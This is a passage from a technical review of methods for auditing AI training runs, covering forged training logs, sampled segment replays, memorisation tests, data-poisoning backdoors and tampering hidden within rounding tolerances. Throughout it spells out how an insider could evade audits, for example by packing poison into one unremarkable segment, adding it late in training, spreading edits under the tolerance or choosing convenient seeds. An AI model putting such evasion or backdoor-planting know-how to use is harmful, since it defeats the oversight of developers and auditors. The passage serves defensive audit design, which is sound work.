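Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, consider a trainer in this position. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a model, for instance because someone has withdrawn consent to the use of their data. Retraining without those examples is reliable but expensive. A dishonest company could instead keep the old model and present a false log of a run that never used them. It would keep all the checkpoints and replace each batch containing an unwanted example with another batch that produces nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and call two datasets forgeable if each can replace the other in this way.

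Such substitutes exist because a training step averages over its batch. Let μ be the average update that the data would produce from the current weights, and let σ² be the variance of the update from a single example, added up over all the weights. For a batch of b randomly chosen examples, the variance of the average is σ²/b. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean, then gives

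P(‖update − μ‖ ≥ ε) ≤ σ² / (bε²).

If two batches both produce updates within ε of μ, those updates are within 2ε of each other. This is more likely with larger batches, even if the two batches share no examples.

Thudi and colleagues tested the idea on LeNet5, a small network, using the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. They searched at random for substitute batches and kept the best. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights were typically about 10<sup>−6</sup> from the logged ones. When they restricted the search to a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance was still below 10<sup>−4</sup>. These are initial results on a very small model, and the low learning rate of 0.01 made forgery easier by keeping every update small. Thudi and colleagues also say that they are not attacking proof-of-learning itself, which Jia and colleagues designed to catch thieves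 who lack the log. They add that some versions of its test might reject their forgeries.

The result nevertheless limits what an auditor can infer from a match within a tolerance. Such a match shows that the declared batch could have produced the logged update, but other batches could have too. An insider might train on a poisoned batch and declare a clean one that has nearly the same effect.

It is unclear how often this would work for a backdoor. Thudi and colleagues replaced ordinary examples with other ordinary examples, which produce similar updates anyway. A poisoned batch has to push the weights somewhere that ordinary batches do not, so a random search seems less likely to find a clean substitute. But they adapted their technique from Shumailov and colleagues, who showed that training on clean data in a carefully chosen order can teach a model behaviour that is absent from the data.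 A clean batch can evidently imitate an unusual update if someone selects it for that purpose.

An auditor has two good defences. One is to require identical bits, so that even a distance of 10<sup>−6</sup> fails the check. Thudi and colleagues assumed that rounding made this impossible, but an auditor with matching hardware and software can now do it. The other is to derive the batches from a seed that the trainer committed to before training, instead of accepting the trainer's list, so that the trainer cannot choose convenient examples. Shavit's proposal that trainers commit to the data order in advance would serve this purpose.

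### SciCheck

Nguyen and colleagues' proposed system, SciCheck, adopts several of these remedies. The trainer divides the run into segments of 50 steps. At the end of each epoch, the trainer puts that epoch's checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. After the trainer publishes the root, a random draw selects the segments that the auditor will check. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes the others, which reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in the experiments.

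The auditor replays each selected segment and divides the error by the distance the replay moved. This makes the tolerance relative to the movement, as Fang and colleagues recommended, so a forger should gain nothing by making the movements tiny. To set the tolerance, the auditor first trains a reference model and replays segments of that run to see how much honest segments vary. The auditor also uses the reference run to build a statistical test for abnormal patterns in the gradients the trainer reports.

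Nguyen and colleagues tried the system on three kinds of small network, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters each: a classifier for particle-physics data, a classifier for pictures of cats and dogs, and an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images of digits. They did 1,620 training runs for the main experiment. Some of the dishonest trainers reversed the sign of part of the gradient at every step, some corrupted part of the training data, and some stopped early and invented the rest of the run.

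| | Physics classifier | Picture classifier | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.966 | 0.906 | 0.976 |
| Honest runs rejected | 0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Dishonest runs accepted | 4.4% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| Accepted when 10% of the run was invented | 38% | 47% | 31% |

The F1 score combines the share of dishonest runs the system caught with the share of its rejections that were correct. A perfect system scores 1, and one that rejected every run would have scored 0.40 here.

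These scores are high largely because most of the attacks were easy to catch. Reversed gradients and corrupted data affected every segment, so replaying any one segment was enough to detect them, and the system rejected every such run. The only dishonest runs it accepted were those the trainer had partly invented. When only a tenth of the run was invented, the system accepted between 31% and 47% of them, and it would presumably have accepted more if the invented part had been smaller.

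The picture classifier's computations did not repeat exactly on the GPU, so the replay had to tolerate some error. The tolerance varied between 5% and 84% of the distance the weights moved in a segment, depending on the auditor's reference run, and it let one forged segment pass. The trainer had computed 35 of that segment's 50 steps before stopping, so the error was 58%, within the tolerance of 65%. Nguyen and colleagues did not test logs designed to deceive the replay, which the earlier attackers had used.

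Checking a submitted run with SciCheck took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model. Almost all of it was for the reference run and the statistical test. Replaying ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, whereas retraining the medium-sized models took 6 to 25 seconds. The replays alone performed as well as the full system on two of the networks and slightly better on the third. An auditor who could replay training bit for bit would not need a reference run to set a tolerance, so could probably omit both it and the statistical test.

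### The chance of catching a small change

How many segments an auditor should check depends on how much of the run might be false. Suppose that a share s of the segments is false, that replaying a false segment always exposes it, and that the auditor draws k segments at random. Each draw has a probability of 1 − s of landing on an honest segment. The probability that all k draws do so is (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance of catching the trainer is

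P = 1 − (1 − s)<sup>k</sup>.

This formula is exact if the auditor may draw the same segment twice. If not, the chance of catching an invented segment is slightly higher, because each honest segment drawn leaves fewer honest ones to draw next. Measurements by Nguyen and colleagues agree fairly well with the formula. With ten checks, it predicts that at most 35% of runs that are one-tenth invented will pass, and at most 3% of those that are three-tenths invented. In the experiments, 31% to 49% of the first group and 2% to 4% of the second passed.

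If a trainer has forged half the segments, seven checks will catch the forgery with a probability of 1 − 0.5<sup>7</sup>, or 99.2%, whether the run has a hundred segments or a million. But if a trainer has altered only one segment out of 10,000, a hundred checks will catch it with a probability of 1 − 0.9999<sup>100</sup>, or about 1%.

| Share of segments that are false | 7 checks | 29 checks | 100 checks | 1,000 checks |
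|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 52% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7% | 25% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.07% | 0.3% | 1% | 10% |

Dividing the run into shorter segments does not improve the chance of catching a single altered one. Each segment takes less compute to check, but there are proportionally more segments to choose from.

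This matters for backdoors because they may need as few as 250 malicious documents, the number in an experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite. If an insider slipped one undeclared document into each of 250 segments out of 10,000, a hundred checks would have a 92% chance of catching this. If the insider put all 250 into one segment, the chance would fall to 1%. Later training might weaken a backdoor learned in one short burst, but the insider could reduce that risk by adding the documents near the end of the run.

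It would make sense for an auditor to re-execute the last part of every run in full, along with any segment that contains an unusually large update, an interruption or a manual restart, and to draw only the remaining checks at random. Tests of whether a checkpoint has memorised its declared data might reveal other suspicious segments. These measures make the auditor more likely to catch a careless insider, but an insider who knows the rules can cheat in an unremarkable segment in the middle of the run, where only the random checks apply.

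## Proof-of-training-data and poison in the declared data

Replaying segments at random leaves most of a training run unexamined. In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed tests that need so little compute that an auditor can run them on every segment and reserve most replays for segments that look wrong. They called their goal proof-of-training-data, a procedure by which a trainer convinces an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular model.

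Proof-of-training-data must meet a stricter standard than proof-of-learning because the opponent is the trainer, who has the real training history and may use any feasible amount of computation to falsify it.

### What makes a transcript valid

The trainer gives the auditor a transcript T = {D, M, W}. D is the training data in order, M contains the settings and seeds, and W is the series of checkpoints, which must end in the delivered weights. If D* is the dataset the trainer really used, the auditor's procedure has to satisfy

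P(accept) ≥ 1 − δ<sub>1</sub> when D = D*, and

P(reject) ≥ 1 − δ<sub>2</sub> when D ≠ D*,

where δ<sub>1</sub> and δ<sub>2</sub> are small error rates. The condition on rejection has to hold for every false transcript that a trainer could feasibly construct.

Choi and colleagues do not claim to have met that condition. They write that an efficient auditor will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples, and they aim to detect larger falsifications.

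### What a checkpoint remembers

For a short time, a model does better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. For an example d and a checkpoint with weights W, Choi and colleagues measure this memorisation as

M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on d).

The auditor computes M for a small sample of each segment's declared examples, using the checkpoints before and after the segment. If the trainer used those examples, M rises sharply at the checkpoint that ends the segment and then fades. M does not rise this way at an invented checkpoint.

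The same measurements limit how much declared data the trainer could have left out. The auditor looks at how M changed for unseen text and finds the mark below which the lowest 10% of those changes fall. Few of the examples that the trainer really used should fall below this mark. But about 10% of any skipped examples should, because the model has never seen them either. If the trainer skipped a share κ of the segment, then at least 0.1κ of the declared examples fall below the mark, so

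κ ≤ (share of declared examples below the mark) / 0.1.

If 2% of the sampled examples fall below it, for instance, the trainer skipped at most 20% of the segment.

Choi and colleagues examined memorisation in Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. Memorisation was stronger in the model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 70 million, which is encouraging for audits of large models. It weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low, and in the smallest model it became hard to see. An insider who wants a backdoor to last has reason to add it near the end of training.

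### Fixing the starting point and the order

The forgeries that defeated proof-of-learning relied on convenient starting weights or on examples designed to push the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues block both by deriving the run's seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d<sub>1</sub>) ∘ H(d<sub>2</sub>) ∘ … ∘ H(d<sub>a</sub>) ∘ r).

Here H is a hash function, ∘ joins strings, and r is a short number the trainer may pick. A public generator turns s into the starting weights and the order of the data. If a forger alters one example to suit a particular checkpoint, s changes, which changes the starting weights and the position of every example. The model then no longer trains on the altered example at the weights it was designed for.

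The auditor can use the memorisation measurements to check the declared data order. If a checkpoint were unrelated to its declared segment, about half of that segment's examples would score above the median for the whole dataset. A much larger share is evidence that the trainer used the declared order.

This defence requires the dataset to exist before training starts, so Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning.

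Finally, the auditor replays every segment that failed a test, plus a few chosen at random. Each replay must match the declared checkpoint within a tolerance that depends on how far the weights moved. The random replays also show how far the weights normally move in a segment, which the auditor needs to know in case the trainer added undeclared data throughout the run.

### The experiments of 2023

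Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the 18,000-step run into 18 segments. They then simulated several kinds of cheating.

| What the trainer did | Memorisation test | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joined two different runs after the ninth checkpoint | Memory of earlier segments broke off | Sudden large change in the weights |
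| Invented checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones | Expected rise was missing | Loss on unseen text could look normal |
| Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | Even 5% looked different from none, but the test gives only an upper limit | A replay is needed to confirm the omission |
| Added 50% more web text to one segment | Found nothing | Weights moved unusually far, and a replay did not match |
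| Added 5% more data to one segment, taken from computer code | Found nothing | Weights moved unusually far, and a replay did not match |

The tests added as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run. This figure comes from sampling 1% of the examples and computing four losses for each, where each loss takes a third of the computation of a training gradient (0.01 × 4 × ⅓ ≈ 1.3%). It excludes replays, and replaying one segment of an 18-segment run adds another 5.6%.

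The memorisation test cannot find added data because the auditor can only test examples that the trainer has declared. The auditor can otherwise only check how far the weights moved, which reveals a large addition, or a fairly large one of an unusual kind. Choi and colleagues did not measure the smallest addition that this check would detect. They acknowledge that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments or small edits to the weights, and that it cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. A trainer might also hide a large movement by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while.

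### How little poison a backdoor needs

Two years later, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) showed how serious this limit is. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

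The figure of 250 documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite comes from this experiment. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

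The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tried, 5% of one segment, was about 25 million tokens. The poison that Souly and colleagues used was nearly 60 times smaller and would have fitted into one of GPT-2's 18,000 training batches. The two teams trained different models, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is so wide that the low-compute tests would very probably miss a backdoor of this kind. An exact replay of the right segment would expose it, but the auditor could not tell from the tests which segment to replay.

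Packing the poison into very few batches may not work. Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they put more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the switch. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on the poison. If so, an insider would have to spread the poison over more batches, which would give random replays a better chance of finding some of it.

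Souly and colleagues also tested only simple backdoors, and they did not test whether these survive post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted in pretraining data persisted through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, so survival looks likely, at least with more poison. The poison in that study made up 0.1% of the tokens, about 600 times the share that Souly and colleagues needed in their largest model.

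A secret loyalty seems to take more data than a fixed trigger. When Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned a model to respond to one set phrase, the backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. When they trained a model to be loyal to a politician, a narrow loyalty, it took the full training file of about 60,000 conversations for the backdoor to work 70% of the time. An undeclared addition of that size would be easier to notice, although a more skilful attacker might need less data.

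### Later attempts to catch added data

Liu and Sharma designed their 2026 system partly to close this gap. After every training step, a program running beside the trainer's code multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and records a hash of the result. They call this record a sketch. Changing only a few weights is almost certain to alter the sketch, so someone who edits the model between steps would have to change a great many weights in a coordinated way to keep it the same. The program also replays a randomly chosen 1% of the steps.

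Liu and Sharma tested the system on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It slowed training by up to 19% and used up to 11% more memory. In direct comparisons, it reliably detected data added in amounts large enough for poisoning, which the method of Choi and colleagues did not. They also tried to change a model's behaviour while keeping its sketch the same, and every attempt they plotted was still detectable.

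An insider might exploit two weaknesses. First, Liu and Sharma spread the undeclared data evenly through the run, which makes it easier for random replays to catch. If an insider could install a backdoor in 20 steps, replaying 1% of steps would have only a 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 18%, chance of catching it. Second, the practical version assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the recording program, which runs on the trainer's own machines and is protected by disguised code. An engineer with full control of those machines might be able to tamper with it.

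Other recent work has kept memorisation tests in a supporting role. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists them alongside partial re-running as ways to check a transcript. Su and colleagues classify them as lightweight evidence that a trainer used certain data, and check the training process itself by comparing gradients.

### When the poison is in the declared data

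None of these methods helps if the poisoned documents are in the declared dataset. The memorisation test only confirms that the model trained on them, and a perfect replay reproduces the backdoor, just as rebuilding xz from its release archive would have reproduced its backdoor.

Even an honest trainer can declare poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case from 2025 in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. If a second team at DeepSeek had repeated the run from the same files, it would have produced the same vulnerable model.

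Replay still helps by narrowing the search. Once the auditor has reproduced the whole run, any planted behaviour must have come from the declared data, code, settings or starting weights. People can inspect all of these, but the dataset is by far the largest.

### What inspection can find

To test an AI monitor, Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations into ordinary ones and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. They then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5.

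| Share of poison in the data | Conversations given the top rating | Of these, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These numbers are very small, but Lamerton and Roger reasonably point out that a single correct hit is enough to start an investigation.

Sampling would not work for the 250 poisoned documents. If documents average 1,700 tokens, the dataset for a model with 13 billion parameters contains about 150 million of them, and a random sample of 100 has roughly a 1 in 6,000 chance of including a poisoned one. The monitor would have to read every document. A monitor as large as the model would need about a third of the training computation for this, since reading takes a forward pass but no backward pass. A monitor one-tenth the size would need about a thirtieth. The monitor would also have to be extremely accurate, because wrongly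 flagging one clean document in a thousand would give the auditor 150,000 false alarms and at most 250 real ones.

Simpler filters take less compute but are easy to evade. A common one flags text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model predicts poorly. This should catch the random tokens that Souly and colleagues used. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test on fine-tuning data for three tasks, in which the poisoned examples were easier to predict than the clean ones. When set to flag fewer than 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poison on one task and none on the other two. Flagging unusually predictable text would have worked much better on those two, but an auditor would have had to know that in advance.

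*GradSentry* (2026) splits the gradient from each training example into independent components and measures how evenly the gradient's strength is spread among them. Poisoned examples tended to have a more even spread, and removing them left the model's ordinary performance intact. An auditor who replays training already computes gradients, but usually for whole batches, so getting them for single examples would take extra work. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, and it is not yet known whether the method works on pretraining data.

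Some poison may not be recognisable from the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report one kind that survived all 11 dataset defences they tried, although two of those defences found every example of an ordinary trigger phrase in control tests. Reading the data therefore protects well against conventional backdoors but only weakly against the most careful attackers.

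Knowing where the data came from may help an auditor find problems that reading it would miss. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that text written by one model can pass on that model's preferences to another even after strict content filtering. It suggests tracking the origin of such text and testing the model that wrote it. A training transcript would then have to name the model that wrote each synthetic document, and the auditor would need access to that model.

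### Reconstructing a trigger from examples

If inspection does turn up poisoned examples, the auditor will want to know everything that triggers the backdoor, because a trigger can be a writing style or a sentence structure as well as a fixed phrase. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker cannot use poisoned labels to create a trigger rule so complicated that nobody else could work it out. Such a rule would be like a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature.

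The argument is short. Let V(x) be 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker takes a set S of examples labelled according to V and trains a model on them. Let B(model, x) be 1 if the model gives the malicious response to x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is a program that predicts V from examples, and it is as accurate as the backdoor is reliable. Installing the backdoor is therefore the same task as learning its rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker had can run the same training and recover the rule equally well. If a rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker cannot install it by poisoning either.

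Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the trigger was a high number in one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models responded correctly to 86% to 94% of new lists, and the defender's models identified the triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than guessing. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned the rule. The defender was also at almost no disadvantage against three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, style and word patterns.

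This result is of limited help to an auditor because the defender in the proof has examples already marked as triggers or non-triggers. After a replay, the auditor has every poisoned example the attacker used, but they are unmarked and mixed in with millions of others. Kaneko also tried generating candidate triggers by searching for inputs that produced the malicious response. This worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings, but mostly failed within 10,000 examples when it required ten. The search also required knowing the malicious response, which an auditor would first have to discover.

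The proof does not cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights or plants by manipulating the random numbers used in training. Kaneko notes that none of the known cryptographic backdoors relies on labels alone. Full re-execution would expose an undeclared edit to the weights, and the random numbers are safe if the trainer could not choose the seed. Replay therefore complements Kaneko's proof fairly well, because it deals with the routes the proof leaves out, and any backdoor introduced through labels is at least possible to reconstruct.

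The transcript also helps if somebody discovers a trigger after the model is in use. The auditor can try the trigger on the saved checkpoints, find the segment in which the backdoor first appeared, and concentrate on the data used up to that point. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping auditable records of where training data came from, which the auditor could use to trace the poisoned documents to the website, contractor or employee that supplied them.

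## Tampering within the margin allowed for rounding error

A dishonest trainer could use the tolerance meant for rounding errors to change the model. Each change would have to be tiny, but the trainer would have thousands of chances to make one during a training run.

### Limits on each operation

The most detailed study of such a tolerance, *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), concerns finished models. Customers who pay a company to run a model cannot see whether it ran the right one. *TAO* proposes letting anyone repeat the computation and dispute the result if the two outputs differ too much. The models tested consist of 1,000 to 5,000 operations, such as matrix multiplications. In a dispute, the two parties narrow their disagreement down to one operation and check whether the company's output for it lies within a set limit.

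Yao and colleagues calculate this limit in two ways. The theoretical limit follows from the rules of floating-point arithmetic, under which each addition can introduce a relative error of at most u. For 32-bit numbers, u is 2<sup>−24</sup>. When a computer adds n numbers x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>n</sub>, the worst case is

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ × (|x<sub>1</sub>| + … + |x<sub>n</sub>|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

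In practice, some errors are upward and others downward, so they partly cancel. If the errors are independent and average zero, replacing γ with about 4u√(n − 1) gives a limit that still holds at least 99.93% of the time. For a sum with 4,096 additions, this limit is 16 times smaller.

To set the empirical limit, Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs, using four types of NVIDIA GPU, and recorded how far each operation's output differed from one GPU to another. Each output is a long list of numbers, so they set separate limits for the median difference, the 95th percentile and other points of the distribution. For each limit, they tripled the largest value they had seen. The differences were typically between 10<sup>−6</sup> and 10<sup>−5</sup>, and did not grow systematically from the first operation to the last. In the language models, the differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller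 than the theoretical limits.

To test the limits, Yao and colleagues acted as a dishonest company that knows the model, the input and every limit. They searched for small changes to the operations' outputs that would together change the model's answer, while keeping each change within its limit. The ranges below cover five groups of target answers, from those to which the model originally assigned a fairly high probability to those to which it assigned the lowest.

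| Share of attacks that succeeded | BERT-large (text) | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit, worst case | 15–59% | 0% | 6–13% |
| Theoretical limit, allowing for cancellation | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Empirical limit | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No tampering attempt succeeded under the empirical limits, even when Yao and colleagues loosened them threefold. The limits also caused no disputes in 1,000 honest runs.

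However, the zeros for Qwen3-8B depend partly on the choice of targets. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Even in the easiest group, the target scored on average about 18 points below the token the model chose. The attack narrowed this gap by about 0.8 points under the empirical limits and by 2 points under the loosened ones. A shift of 0.8 points would change the model's choice if the second most likely token was already half as likely as the first. Yao and colleagues note that tolerated differences can decide such close cases, and suggest agreeing on a rule for near-ties in advance.

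### From one forward pass to a training run

Much of this also applies to training, because the forward and backward passes of a training step are built from similar operations. Yao and colleagues propose, but did not test, a method for disputes about training in which the parties first find the earliest step on which they disagree and then the operation within that step.

The finding that small changes achieve little when a finished model is answering questions does not carry over to training. Those changes leave the weights as they were, whereas a change made during training alters the weights that the next step starts from, so changes accumulate. The auditor does not see this accumulation, because each replay starts from the trainer's own checkpoint, which already contains all the earlier changes.

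The number format also matters. Yao and colleagues used 32-bit numbers, but developers commonly train large models partly in 16-bit formats, which round more coarsely. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two when checking the outputs of finished models. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the honest errors were often as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter an answer. With 32-bit numbers, the honest errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller.

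A simple example shows how changes within a tolerance could add up. Suppose that a run has 1,000 segments, that the weights move the same distance L in each, and that the auditor accepts a deviation of 0.1% of that distance. If e<sub>i</sub> is the deviation in segment i, the length of the total deviation is given by

‖e<sub>1</sub> + … + e<sub>1000</sub>‖² = Σ‖e<sub>i</sub>‖² + 2 Σ<sub>i<j</sub> e<sub>i</sub> · e<sub>j</sub>.

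The products e<sub>i</sub> · e<sub>j</sub> are positive when two deviations point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposite ones. If honest errors point in random directions, these products average out to zero, and the total deviation is about √1000 × 0.001L, or 3% of one segment's movement. A trainer who pushes in the same direction every time gets 1000 × 0.001L, or all of one segment's movement. That is small compared with the movement over the entire run, but the trainer can use all of it for one hidden purpose.

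This calculation assumes that later training does not undo the push. If each segment removed 1% of the accumulated deviation, the total would stop growing at 0.1L, because each segment would then remove as much as it added. Training does pull the weights back when a deviation raises the loss on the training data. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) discusses a proof that an attacker who can alter gradients only by a bounded amount cannot steer learning arbitrarily if the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl). Neural network losses are not convex, and the paper offers the proof only as an analogy. A backdoor has no effect on ordinary data, so ordinary training may do little to undo it.

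Later training can also amplify a deviation. When Jia and colleagues replayed a full ResNet-20 training run, rounding alone made the result almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. The 3% is therefore only the error that rounding adds directly in an honest run, and the final weights may differ by far more.

### Attacks on fine-tuning runs

Jin and colleagues tested whether a single edit to the weights could be small enough to fall within the tolerance. In four language and image models, they looked for the smallest edit that would plant a backdoor or change one chosen answer. They made this as easy as possible for the attacker by letting every weight change and requiring the edit to work on only one example. The edits were still orders of magnitude larger than the errors from an honest replay. They also tried two published methods of writing a backdoor into a model's weights,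 and both caused large deviations in the edited parts of the model.

An auditor who checked the segment containing a single edit would therefore detect it. But Jin and colleagues did not test edits spread over many segments. An edit 1,000 times larger than the tolerance could in principle be divided among 1,000 segments, if the early parts lasted until the end of training.

Su and colleagues chose examples on which a model only narrowly preferred the right answer, then fine-tuned it for 100 steps, adding a small push towards the wrong answer at each step. They compared several auditing methods by finding the strongest push that each would let through. With no audit, the attack changed 86% of the chosen answers in Qwen3-4B and all of them in BERT-large and ResNet-152. With the memorisation test from Choi and colleagues, the figure for Qwen3-4B was still 86%.

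Su and colleagues also tested a tolerance based on the distance between two sets of weights, as in proof-of-learning. Rounding errors build up during the replay, so longer segments need a larger tolerance, which allowed more tampering.

| Steps per segment | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

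A trainer can thus deliberately change a model while staying within such a tolerance, at least when the aim is to change a few answers that were already close. Su and colleagues did not try to plant a backdoor or a secret loyalty this way, and did not attack a long pretraining run.

They did find some evidence that such changes can last. In runs of 10,000 steps, they pushed towards each of ten wrong answers during 100 randomly selected steps, with no audit restricting the push. All ten attacks succeeded, and the models' overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. Later training therefore does not always undo a push, although these pushes could be much stronger than an auditor's tolerance would allow.

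Small numerical differences can matter even when they don't build up. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) and *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) have shown that a network can contain hidden behaviour that appears only on particular hardware or software.

### Tighter limits, direction tests and exact matching

Su and colleagues propose defending against this attack with a tighter limit based on gradients. After replaying a segment, the auditor computes the gradient for the same batch twice, once with the replayed weights and once with the trainer's, and compares the two using separate limits for different percentiles, as in TAO. This reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on all three models, even with segments of 2,000 steps. Before Su and colleagues added a safety margin, the limits wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest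 segments in any test.

Success rates after 100 steps are a poor guide to a long run, so it is more informative to look at how far the attack moved the wrong answer's score. With one-step segments, no attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded under either the weight limit or the gradient limit, but over 100 steps the score still rose by an average of 0.00013 under the weight limit and 0.0000015 under the gradient limit. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, a million steps would raise the score by 1.3 under the weight limit and 0.015 under the gradient limit. The unrestricted attack, which changed 86% of answers, raised it by 0.6. By this rough estimate, an attack would succeed in a long run under the weight limit but not under the gradient limit.

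The gradient limit may be less effective against backdoors. If the trainer's weights differ from the replayed ones by a small amount δ, the gradients differ by about Hδ, where H is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Where the loss is nearly flat, a fairly large δ hardly changes the gradient. A backdoor that does nothing on ordinary batches might involve such a change, and Su and colleagues' attack did not search for one. Limiting the weight difference as well would be prudent. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimizer's running averages, which an auditor would have to check separately.

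As another defence, the auditor could test whether the deviations point in a consistent direction by adding together the differences between the trainer's weights and the replayed weights for each segment. In the example above, after 100 randomly chosen segments, honest errors would add up to about 0.01L and a constant push to 0.1L. The tenfold gap would be easy to see, and the auditor would have replayed only a tenth of the run. Yao, Su, Jin and their colleagues all measure only the size of the differences, not their direction.

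Such a test would need calibration, because honest errors may not be entirely random. Two types of GPU might round the same operation in consistently different ways, which would look like a deliberate push. A dishonest trainer could also vary the direction of the changes from one segment to the next. These would usually add up more slowly, but different changes to the weights can sometimes serve the same purpose.

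Exact matching is the most reliable defence because it leaves no margin to exploit, and some systems make it possible even on different GPUs. It works particularly well against gradual tampering. A trainer limited to tiny changes has to make them in a large share of the segments, and an exact replay of any one of those segments would reveal the tampering, so a few random checks would probably be enough.

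### Random choices that suit the trainer

A trainer who picks the seeds or the order of the data can choose them to influence the model and still pass a check that requires an exact match. The transcript includes these choices, so the auditor repeats them and gets the same model.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that a trainer who uses the prescribed data and training algorithm, and controls only the random numbers, can still plant a backdoor. The proof covers a simple kind of model that passes its input through a fixed set of random calculations and learns only how to combine the results. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical method can detect the backdoor, even with full access to the weights and training data. Testing whether the starting numbers look random, as in proof-of-learning, would not help, because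 a test that could tell them from properly generated ones would also detect the backdoor.

The proof shows that an auditor cannot rely on inspecting the random numbers afterwards. It applies to specific algorithms, however. Large language models differ from these because training adjusts nearly all their weights, and the proof does not show that a backdoor hidden in the starting weights would survive those adjustments.

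The order of the training data can have large effects on ordinary neural networks. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov et al., 2021) reports that a harmful order lowered a model's accuracy by almost 80 percentage points in the worst cases. Nobody would overlook a drop that large, but the paper also showed that a chosen order can teach a model something absent from its data. Thudi and colleagues drew on this second result for their forged logs.

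The remedy is for the auditor to draw the seed that fixes every random choice in the run, after the trainer has committed to the data, code and settings. In Su and colleagues' system, the customer similarly fixes the seeds and data order before the outside firm starts training. If the trainer does not trust the auditor either, each can commit to a secret number before seeing the other's, and they can hash the two numbers together to make a seed that neither controls.

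If trainers commit to the data order before training, as Shavit proposes, they cannot change it later, but they could still commit to an order designed for a purpose. Choi and colleagues make this impractical by deriving the seed from the dataset, because nobody can work backwards from a desired order to a dataset that produces it. The trainer can still try different values of the short number that also goes into the seed, and with a million attempts could expect to find an outcome that occurs by chance once in a million. That many full pretraining runs would be far too expensive, but a trainer could afford to try many values for a short fine-tuning run, or for a property visible in the starting weights alone.

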